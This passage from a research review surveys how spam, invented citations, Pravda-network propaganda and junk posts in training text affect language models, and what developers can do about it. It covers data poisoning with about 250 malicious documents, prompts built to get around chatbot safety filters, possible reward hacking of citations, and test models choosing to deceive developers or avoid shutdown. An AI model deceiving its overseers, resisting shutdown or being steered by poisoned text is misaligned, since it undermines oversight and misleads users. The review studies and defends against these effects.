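It is less clear that rewards caused the rise. Most of it happened in the first stage of post-training, when the models learn to imitate example answers without rewards. After that stage, the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times those of the base model. They rose to 17 times after training on preferences, then stayed there. The models may have learned to follow instructions, even when asked for sources they have no information about.

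Fabrication did not rise most for obscure works, although Naboulsi had also predicted that it would because the incentive to invent a citation is strongest there. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the rewards during training.

Some evidence suggests that a careless reward would make the problem worse. Naboulsi trained a simple program to choose between answers using only the number and appearance of their citations. It picked a final model's answer over a base model's in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations. So the program mostly rewarded having more citations, whether they were real or made up.

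A later addition to the study shows that the label "base model" is unreliable. Qwen2.5-72B, released as a base model, fabricated citations in 47.8% of its answers when given only the question and in 71.7% when asked for citations, much like the post-trained models. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The model's pretraining text may have included many chatbot answers, from which a base model can pick up an assistant's style.

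In the smallest family, Naboulsi also trained a classifier on the numbers inside the final model as it wrote each citation. Given one real and one fabricated citation, the classifier could tell which was which about 89% of the time. So the model processes the two differently even though both look right, though this doesn't show that it can recognize a fake citation. The difference would be surprising if pretraining had taught the model that a reference only has to look right, and so to treat all references alike.

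The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model with web search judged most of the citations, and when Naboulsi checked 60 that it had called fabricated, 12 were not. Naboulsi did all the checking by hand alone. The models tested are also much weaker than the best ones now in use. These problems are too small to explain the differences between stages and prompts, but other models could have quite different rates.

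### Invented references return to the web

People publish some of the references that models invent, and web crawlers can then collect them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for invented references among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, which holds journal articles, and from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review.

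Zhao and colleagues counted references whose titles they could not find in large databases or on Google Scholar. Some of these are ordinary mistakes or works that the databases miss. Such references existed before ChatGPT, so the researchers treated the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the increase. By August 2025, invented references made up an estimated 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the four collections and 1.9% in the fourth, SSRN, a server for social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

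This count is probably too low because it leaves out real titles with false authors or dates. Most of the affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones, so the problem isn't limited to a few people who publish nonsense. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Half of them were from the most recent conference.

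Peer review removes few invented citations. Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of them, and a growing number of these entries match no real publication. An author who searches for an invented title to check that it exists may therefore find an entry for it.

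Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn these references, because developers often train on the same open papers, but they did not test this. If Niimi's threshold of roughly 90 citations applies here, most invented references probably appear in too few places for a model to memorise. References that authors copy from one another's bibliographies are more worrying because they could appear often enough.

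These references also get into a corpus much more easily than a bait page does. They appear in well-written papers, which quality classifiers tend to favour and developers collect on purpose, as Olmo 3's developers did with scientific PDFs. Removing every spam page from the web crawl would leave the fake references in place. To find them, a developer would have to look up each reference in a database that might already list some of the fakes.

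## Does such text make a model less truthful or worse behaved?

Junk text could cause problems beyond invented citations, and people who worry about this make three claims. The most modest is that models repeat particular falsehoods common on the web. A broader claim is that junk makes a model less reliable in general, even on subjects the junk never mentions. The boldest is that junk changes a model's character, for example by making it more callous or more willing to help with a crime.

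There is good evidence that falsehoods repeated in training text make a model less truthful. The evidence that such text makes a model less reliable in general is mixed, and the evidence that it worsens a model's character is weak. None of this evidence comes from an experiment on web spam.

### Falsehoods that many people believe

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely in a model's training text. If the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis appears on enough web pages, a model that predicts web text well should repeat it. By contrast, GPT-3 made an ordinary mistake when it gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643), because it did not learn that answer from a web page. Larger models should make fewer ordinary mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods, because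 they learn their training text better.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The largest GPT-3 model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. These scores counted "No comment" as true. When answers also had to be informative, the scores were 21% and 87%.

Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions with the same wording but no popular misconception behind them, so the wording can't explain the trend. The 58% figure doesn't reflect how often models normally make errors, because the researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 reliably answered correctly.

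The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reported in January 2025 that the most capable models now often score highest on the benchmark. Post-training is probably a large part of the reason, since it rewards correct answers rather than answers that resemble web text. Capable models can also learn from the many web pages that debunk popular myths.

Flaws in TruthfulQA make it hard to tell how much models have really improved. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without looking at the questions. A new version, released in response, offers two answers to each question. *Judging by the cover* reports that a formula using only six surface features, such as an answer's length and its number of negations, still scores 68.9% on the new version, compared with 50% for guessing.

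TruthfulQA also doesn't show where the falsehoods came from. Novels, forums and newspapers all mention myths such as broken mirrors bringing bad luck, so removing every spam page would leave most of these myths in the corpus.

### The Pravda network

Some false claims can be traced to a source that produces them in bulk. Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, believes the network mainly aims to influence language models rather than human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). This practice is now called "LLM grooming".

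In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their responses, debunked them in 48% and refused to answer in 18%. Of the 450 responses, 56 linked to Pravda sites (figures from Ridl, an online journal about Russia).

The links suggest that training was not the main cause. A chatbot that links to a page has usually found it with a web search, which it could do even if the page had never been in its training text.

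Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, also criticised NewsGuard's method, saying that it had not published all its prompts, had used obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two cities, four times each. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but just four of those used the site to support the claim. About ten others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which does little to warn readers.

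All 34 citations appeared in responses to prompts that were taken from NewsGuard or concerned details only Pravda had reported. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mainly bad pages. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of prompts.

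That argument is stronger against a general takeover of chatbots than against an effect of training. Mohri and colleagues theorize that what a model learns about a claim depends on the ratio of false to accurate pages about it. Poisoned training text would therefore also be most harmful on obscure subjects. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search turned off.

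Later audits also mostly measure search. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that during that year developers had given the chatbots web access and made them refuse fewer questions. The rate was a little over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covered 11 chatbots.

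NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) described a test with 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. All the falsehoods first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the models can't have learned much about them in pretraining.

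*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, looked at training data directly. It found about 40,000 pages from Pravda's English site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all of them were in one monthly crawl of 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

To see whether such pages reach a model, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could write the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so DFRLab tried older propaganda:

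- Common Crawl had archived an article by the Russian broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, at least 17 times. The model reproduced it almost word for word.
- "Reliable Russian News", a site from another Russian campaign, had nearly 10,000 archived pages. The model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried.
- Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites, loads its articles with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. The archived pages that DFRLab checked were empty.

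Propaganda can therefore pass through a developer's filters, but the number of archived pages is a poor measure of how much gets through. Other sites may also have copied the RT article. DFRLab concludes that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. That goes beyond its evidence, because a model that can recite an article doesn't necessarily present the article's claims as true when someone asks about them.

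### Training on junk posts

Pravda's pages might teach a model false claims about Ukraine, but nobody has suggested that they would make it worse at school science. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested for that kind of general damage with posts from Twitter (now X). They defined junk in two ways:

- By engagement, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions at all.
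- By quality, GPT-4o mini sorted posts into junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and superficial boasting, and high-quality posts, which served as the control. It agreed with human judges on 76% of posts.

Each set of posts had about 1.2 million tokens. Xing and colleagues took four small post-trained models, continued pretraining them on one of the sets, and then trained them briefly on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the original models on the same 5,000 examples. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, which changed the most.

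| Test | Original model | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality posts | Low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
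| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |

Short, popular posts did much more damage than long, ignored ones. On the science questions, the model often answered without reasoning first. Low-quality posts had weaker effects. They made the model much less safe on harmful requests, but high-quality posts were almost as bad.

Two further controls suggest that much of the damage didn't depend on the posts being junk. When the team used cleaned web text from C4, the science score fell to 66.6, about half as far as with short, popular posts, and the score on long texts hardly changed. With posts chosen at random, the score on long texts fell to 76.4 and the risk on harmful requests rose to 83.1. So about three-quarters of the damage on those two tests came from training on tweets of any kind.

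The personality scores are the weakest part of the study. They come from multiple-choice questions about what the model would do in everyday situations, and they vary too erratically to support the claim that junk gives a model a bad character. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 even after training on the control posts. With low-quality posts it was 46.1, but replacing a fifth of them with high-quality posts lowered it to 9.3, well below the 25.8 for high-quality posts alone. In another model, short, popular posts lowered psychopathy from 21.5 to 2.1.

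More instruction training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased it from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which had almost five times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired model still did worse than the original, though the gap narrowed from about 20 points to 17.3 on science, from about 23 to 9 on long texts and from about 27 to 17.4 on harmful requests. But the examples came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. A developer's own post-training is far longer and includes training to refuse harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show that the damage would survive it.

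Short social posts are also an imperfect stand-in for web spam. Most would fail the 50-word minimum that many web filters apply. When the team selected posts by length alone, the short ones raised the risk on harmful requests by 28.6 points more than the long ones did. Selecting by popularity alone made a difference of only 6.4 points. Popularity mattered more for science, but download-bait pages are rarely popular. The set chosen using GPT-4o mini's definition of low quality is the closer match, because that definition includes promotional and "spam-like" text, and it had the weaker effects.

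The dose and timing also differ from those of spam in pretraining. The models trained only on junk in that stage, which came after their post-training. When only 20% of the text was short, popular posts, Llama scored almost the same as with none (71.2 against 72.1 on science, for example). Spam made up 2.2% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, and models normally train on it mixed with other text, before any post-training. If spam acts like these posts, its effect at that share would probably be too small for such tests to detect. Xing and colleagues limit their findings to Twitter.

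### Toxic text that made correction easier

Bad text in pretraining can even help. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens from C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so any harm would have to come from the 4chan text itself.

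They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method, steering, finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the numbers away from it as the model writes. The table shows average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, across a set of 3,000 prompts.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
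| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training on 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but it also made every correction work better. The benefit was greatest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training text and shrank above that. Strong steering made the model trained on 4chan noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had almost no such effect.

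Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions to put them in, so some of them overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept *i* as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|,

where v_i is the direction for that concept, with length 1, and the maximum runs over every other concept *j*. A value of 0 means that the concept overlaps with nothing else. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only 4 dimensions, a concept became less entangled as its share of the training text grew. If a model has read very little abuse, pushing it away from toxicity probably disturbs other things as well.

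The same could be true of spam, so that a model that has read some sales pitches is easier to train out of writing them. But the spam that already gets through filters may be enough for that, and nobody has tested it. The analogy also fails for false facts because, unlike toxic sentences, they can't be recognised from their words. The wrong publication year on the invented page for *A Winter at Carrow Mill* looks just like the right one.

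The experiment in which 4chan text helped and the one in which tweets did harm differ most in the order of training. Li, Chen and colleagues mixed 4chan text into the training data from the start and corrected the model afterwards, as a developer would. Xing and colleagues trained finished assistants on junk, which can undo earlier training, and even C4 text had some of that effect.

### Learning which sources to trust

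A model could also limit the harm by learning to discount unreliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that this can happen without anyone designing it into the training. They worked with a model of 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random strings:

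1. The model trained on "definitions" such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the new name for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a tag that marks the source.
2. It also trained on questions and answers that used the new names, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with another tag never did.
3. The model then trained on definitions of new names, with both tags but no questions. All of these were correct.
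4. The researchers asked questions about the new names.

The model answered better when a definition carried the tag that had been reliable before. Nothing in the third step rewarded it for favoring one tag, so it must have learned to do so in the earlier training. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned something about how to learn. The effect was small, first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and was stronger in larger ones.

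Real pages have no such tags, but their style can serve the same purpose. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of invented people. The model favoured newspaper-style text over a conflicting social media post in 60.7% of tests, and correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5%. When the team invented new sources, the model came to prefer those that agreed with most of the other texts. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) similarly proposes that a model groups sources that share features and learns which groups tend to write true statements.

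This protection might work quite well against crude spam. A page full of keywords and capital letters looks nothing like an encyclopedia, and such pages often contradict better ones. There are several situations in which it should fail:

- Unreliable pages look like reliable ones. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags useless as a guide to accuracy, the model stopped distinguishing between them. Pravda's sites imitate news sites, and a content farm can have a language model write correctly spelled articles in a newspaper style.
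- A trusted source publishes something false. In a version where the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. A spammer who buys a respected site's old domain might benefit from the same habit.
- A source is new. In one test, the model learned more from definitions with a tag it had never met than from those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. If that happens with real pages, a spam site on a fresh domain would start with a good reputation.
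- False pages outnumber accurate ones on a subject. A source that agrees with the majority would then gain trust by being wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way.

A separate experiment supports the last point. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then computed

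share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false)),

where P is the probability the model gives to a solution and the sum covers every wrong solution that the program could have written. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it slightly preferred the truth. When the errors all followed one false rule, it scored 48.8% and had no such preference. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either case.

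Mass-produced falsehoods, such as the stories that Pravda's sites repeat, are rarely random, so training alone may not teach a model to favour the truth unless something else about the pages marks them as unreliable.

All of these experiments used text that researchers made for the purpose, so it is unknown whether a large model learns to distrust real spam in this way.

### Share or number?

Most figures on junk in a corpus are shares, such as 2.2% of tokens, but a share may be the wrong measure for some kinds of harm. According to a summary by DFRLab, researchers from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2025 that 250 malicious documents could be enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. Krestnikov describes the number needed as nearly constant, meaning that a larger corpus didn't dilute the documents enough to make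 them harmless.

At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would be about a millionth of the 200 billion tokens that Wettig and colleagues classified. By that standard, almost any kind of spam is common enough to matter. A filter that removed 97% of the 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl would still leave 1,200.

But the people who wrote the malicious documents were trying to change a model's behaviour, whereas ordinary spammers are trying to attract visitors. A spam page contains no particular behaviour for a model to learn, and a thousand pages on different subjects don't reinforce one another the way 250 coordinated documents do.

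Which measure matters probably depends on what else the corpus contains. If no other page discusses a claim, the number of pages that make it should matter most. If accurate pages exist, the ratio of false to accurate pages on that subject should matter more, whatever the size of the corpus. General reliability and character depend on all of a model's training, so the overall share of such text seems the natural measure for them. Xing and colleagues' results fit this, since most of the damage disappeared when short, popular posts fell to a fifth of the text. This division is an inference, and no single experiment has compared all three cases.

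### An experiment on real spam

Researchers could settle much of this by training models on versions of an open corpus that differ only in their spam. They would first have people check a sample of the pages labelled as spam, because classifiers make mistakes. Five versions would be enough to start with:

| Version of the corpus | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Spam at its usual share, about 2% | The starting point for comparison |
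| The same spam replaced with ordinary pages on the same subjects | Whether the usual amount does any harm |
| The same ordinary text with ten times as much spam | Whether more spam does more harm |
| The usual spam, with a source tag on every page | Whether the model can learn to distrust it |
| The usual number of spam pages in a corpus twice as large | Whether the share or the number matters |

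Every model would then go through the same post-training, including training to refuse harmful requests, because harm found in a base model might never reach users of an assistant. The researchers would test the models before and after post-training, with web search turned off.

The tests would have to separate the three claims. If models only copy falsehoods, spam should cause errors only about things the spam pages mention. If it lowers reliability in general, the models should also do worse on unrelated facts and on reasoning. To look for a change in character, researchers could give the models tasks in which lying or cheating would help them succeed, which would be more convincing than a personality questionnaire. They would need to train several models on each version of the training data from different random starting points, because scores such as those for psychopathy can vary a lot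 by chance.

Running this experiment with small models would be affordable. Li, Chen and colleagues trained each of their billion-parameter models in less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At that rate, pretraining three models on each of the five versions of the data would take a little over a week, or somewhat longer if some versions contain more text. Models of that size are too weak for a convincing test of lying or cheating, so testing for effects on character would require larger and much more expensive models.

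## What should developers who care about alignment do with these pages?

Nobody has yet run a full experiment on real spam, so developers have to rely on indirect evidence when deciding how to handle junk pages. They can remove the pages, give them less weight, have a language model rewrite them, keep them with source tags, or keep them and rely on post-training. Removal is the best default for ordinary spam, because it takes little effort and models can learn almost nothing from the pages. Fluent pages that may contain false statements are a harder case. Adding text that demonstrates good conduct seems to affect a model's behaviour as an assistant more than any amount of cleaning does.

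### Removing pages or giving them less weight

Removing a page prevents every harm that training on it could cause, such as the model learning a false date or a sales pitch. Finding the pages to remove also takes little compute. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. Labelling text with the 140-million-parameter classifier that Wettig and colleagues built therefore takes less than 1% as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text. Removing everything labelled as spam would shrink their corpus by 2.2%. Even if half of those labels were wrong, the developer would lose only about 1% of the good text.

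General quality classifiers are much more wasteful. In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) point out that filtering with a single strict classifier discards around 90% of the data, which can leave too little for the long first stage of pretraining. They combined several milder tests and kept about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. One test scores how hard a page is to read, with separate limits for subjects such as medicine, where good pages tend to be difficult. Models trained on the result scored an average of 2.73 percentage points higher across 11 benchmarks than models trained on FineWeb. The scores don't show how much of the discarded third was spam.

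A developer who distrusts the labels can give suspected spam less weight, for example by including each suspected page with a probability of one in ten. This cuts spam's share from 2.2% to about 0.2% and still gives mislabeled good pages a chance of getting in. It works poorly against false facts, though, because a tenth of the bait pages about an obscure novel could still outnumber the accurate ones. It would be better to find the template or network of domains behind the bait pages and remove every page that belongs to it. The audit of the Slovak corpus made this possible for the content farm it found.

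Developers should clean their text before they build the vocabulary as well as before pretraining. OpenAI probably cleaned its Chinese text too late, which would explain why GPT-4o has hundreds of gambling tokens that it can barely use.

Removal works only on pages that someone can recognise as bad, and a fluent page with false facts can pass every filter.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Developers mostly judge a filter by the benchmark scores of models trained on what it keeps. Wettig and colleagues also used benchmarks to choose the mix of training data. They trained 512 small models, each on a different mix of WebOrganizer's 24 formats, and fitted a program to predict a model's performance from its mix. They then searched for the mix with the best predicted result on MMLU, on HellaSwag, or on both.

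| Format | Original corpus | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |

The search dropped all spam for MMLU but kept more than half of it for HellaSwag. The search penalized moving too far from the original corpus, so a format that makes little difference to the score will tend to stay. The HellaSwag result therefore probably doesn't mean that spam teaches common sense. Wettig and colleagues also warn that the predicted blends are sensitive to noise.

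MMLU, an exam, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, don't measure truthfulness. A model that makes up a citation when asked for one would lose no points on either, or on the other seven benchmarks that Wettig and colleagues used to compare their finished models. The blend tuned for both tests removes spam but nearly doubles the share of listicles, a format in which content farms could easily hide.

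Developers could use the same method to target honesty instead. The small models only had to give a high probability to the right answers, so developers could score them on pairs of true and false statements about obscure subjects. But models with 50 million parameters know very little and might be too weak for the differences to show.

### Useful pages with low scores

A strict filter also discards pages that a developer would want. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) attribute this to giving each page a single quality score, which hides why a page scored badly. They worked with a private Amazon corpus divided into 200 buckets by quality. Developers who use such scores train mostly on bucket 200, so the team looked for good pages in buckets 191 to 199 and 150 to 190.

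Researchers had a language model label 14 million pages for how local the content is and how long it stays true, and added these labels to older ones from Essential-Web, such as how much reasoning a page contains. They trained small models on pages with each label, combined the most useful labels into 12 filters, and tested the filters. The best one kept pages that assume some education, contain a fair amount of reasoning and will not go out of date. Only 10.3% of the text in buckets 191 to 199 passed this filter.

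The team measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicted correct answers. The loss was 10.9% lower on a set of maths problems and 13.7% lower on programming tasks with the filtered text than with text from the top bucket. Filtering buckets 150 to 190 reduced the loss by an average of 22.3% on two sets of maths problems and 19.5% on programming, compared with leaving them unfiltered. On MMLU, the filtered text from buckets 191 to 199 did slightly worse than the top bucket, probably because such a narrow filter removes a lot of general knowledge.

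These results provide little evidence about spam because the buckets seem to be of similar size, which would put even the lower group in the top quarter of the corpus. The filter also doesn't check facts. Essential-Web has a label for technical correctness, which helped with programming, but the winning filter doesn't use it. Varshney and colleagues still give developers a good reason to search their rejected pages for specific kinds of useful text, as long as they check the recovered text for spam.

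### Rewriting bad pages

Rewriting is meant to keep a page's information while changing how it is presented. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this on harmful text, which they scored from 0 (safe) to 5. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages that scored between 1 and 3 with explanations and warnings. For the worst pages, they generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned these into short lessons about why the request is wrong.

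The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of this text, then gave them all the same kind of post-training, including examples of refusals. Even harmless extra training tends to weaken refusals, so they then fine-tuned each model on school maths problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
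|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing the harmful pages made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it, which fits the experiment in which some 4chan text made a model easier to correct. It is less clear that this applies to spam. A model may need to recognise a dangerous request to refuse it, but it doesn't need bait pages to give the right year for a novel. An assistant that searches the web has to recognise spam in its results, so a developer might keep a small, labelled sample for that purpose.

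Rewriting alone improved on the unchanged text by only 5.2 points, and it took a lot of compute. By the rule of thumb above, writing one token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations, while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 10 billion. Developers of larger models use the method anyway. Emami Gohari and colleagues note that about 30% of Nemotron-CC, or 1.9 trillion tokens, is text that language models rephrased from low- and high-quality pages.

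The main danger is that a rewritten page looks more reliable than the original. One of Maini and colleagues' examples starts from a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, followed by boilerplate about comments and registration. The rewritten version drops the boilerplate and turns the caption into a conversation in which a child describes people "hanging from trees". The caption doesn't mention trees, and the mob used a lamp post, so the model introduced an error into an accurate page while rewriting it to be more educational.

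Rewriting a page that is already wrong could be worse. Llama could turn the bait page for *A Winter at Carrow Mill* into a neat paragraph about a 312-page novel from 2019. Both numbers would still be false, but the rewrite would remove the tags, the fake reviews and the words "free PDF", the only signs that might have led a filter to reject the page or a model to distrust it. Developers should therefore rewrite a page only if they can check its facts against another source, such as a library catalogue, and most spam isn't worth that effort.

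### Keeping the pages with source tags

Unlike rewriting, adding a source tag leaves the page unchanged and shows the model where it came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* tested this by putting a domain name such as en.wikipedia.org before each document for the first 90% of training, then leaving it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The tags therefore saved a third of the training text, with almost no extra computation. The final stage without tags was essential, because a model trained with tags throughout averaged only 50.3% when tested without them.

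The researchers also had the models write 4,096 short passages and scored them with a program that detects toxic comments. When prompted with en.wikipedia.org, the tagged model wrote text that was several times less toxic than an ordinary model's unprompted text. The same prompt also made the ordinary model's text less toxic, but by a smaller amount. So a model can learn from tags which kind of writing belongs to which source, and a developer can ask for the better kind. The researchers did not study post-training, so it isn't known whether an assistant would keep this ability.

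Tags had no consistent effect on truthfulness. The tagged model with 1.6 billion parameters beat the ordinary one on TruthfulQA with all three corpora tested (by 38.5% to 35.2% on DCLM-Baseline, for example). But the tagged models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did slightly worse than the ordinary ones.

Domain names are also a weak defence against spammers, who can register new ones at any time. A tag that marks the kind of page would be harder to escape. Maini and colleagues tried this for harmful text by inserting a warning token at random points in it. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can then drop the continuations most likely to lead to that token. After further training on maths, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded when the tag had been used in pretraining, compared with about 30% when it had been used only in post-training.

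A spam tag might work in a similar way. In the experiment on invented biographies, a single tag on the useful text undid most of the damage from junk. The developer would still need a classifier to decide which pages get the tag, but a good page tagged by mistake would at least stay in the corpus. Nobody seems to have tested this on real spam. Tags can also make models worse at some tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, with artificial languages, that models trained with tags were worse than models trained without them at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but did as well with longer prompts.

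### Adding text that shows good behaviour

In *Safety Pretraining*, refusals and moral lessons helped more than rewriting. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested such additions more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the text said about AI. For one model they removed most discussion of AI. For two others they added invented articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the text, in which an AI behaves well or badly in a high-stakes situation. They then gave the models situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

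| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added text | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of good examples improved alignment much more than removing the 9.3% of pages that mentioned AI. The advantage persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The added text lowered average scores on capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

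Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Only one model was trained on each version of the text, and the good examples didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the original pages and added notes to them. They used Maini and colleagues' classifier to find harmful pages in a sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and chose an equal amount of harmless text. A language model then wrote a first-person note for each page, judging what it had read so far against a written list of values. The notes averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text. Each follows a special token that later marks the assistant's replies, so a model trained on this text learns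 to connect that token with those values.

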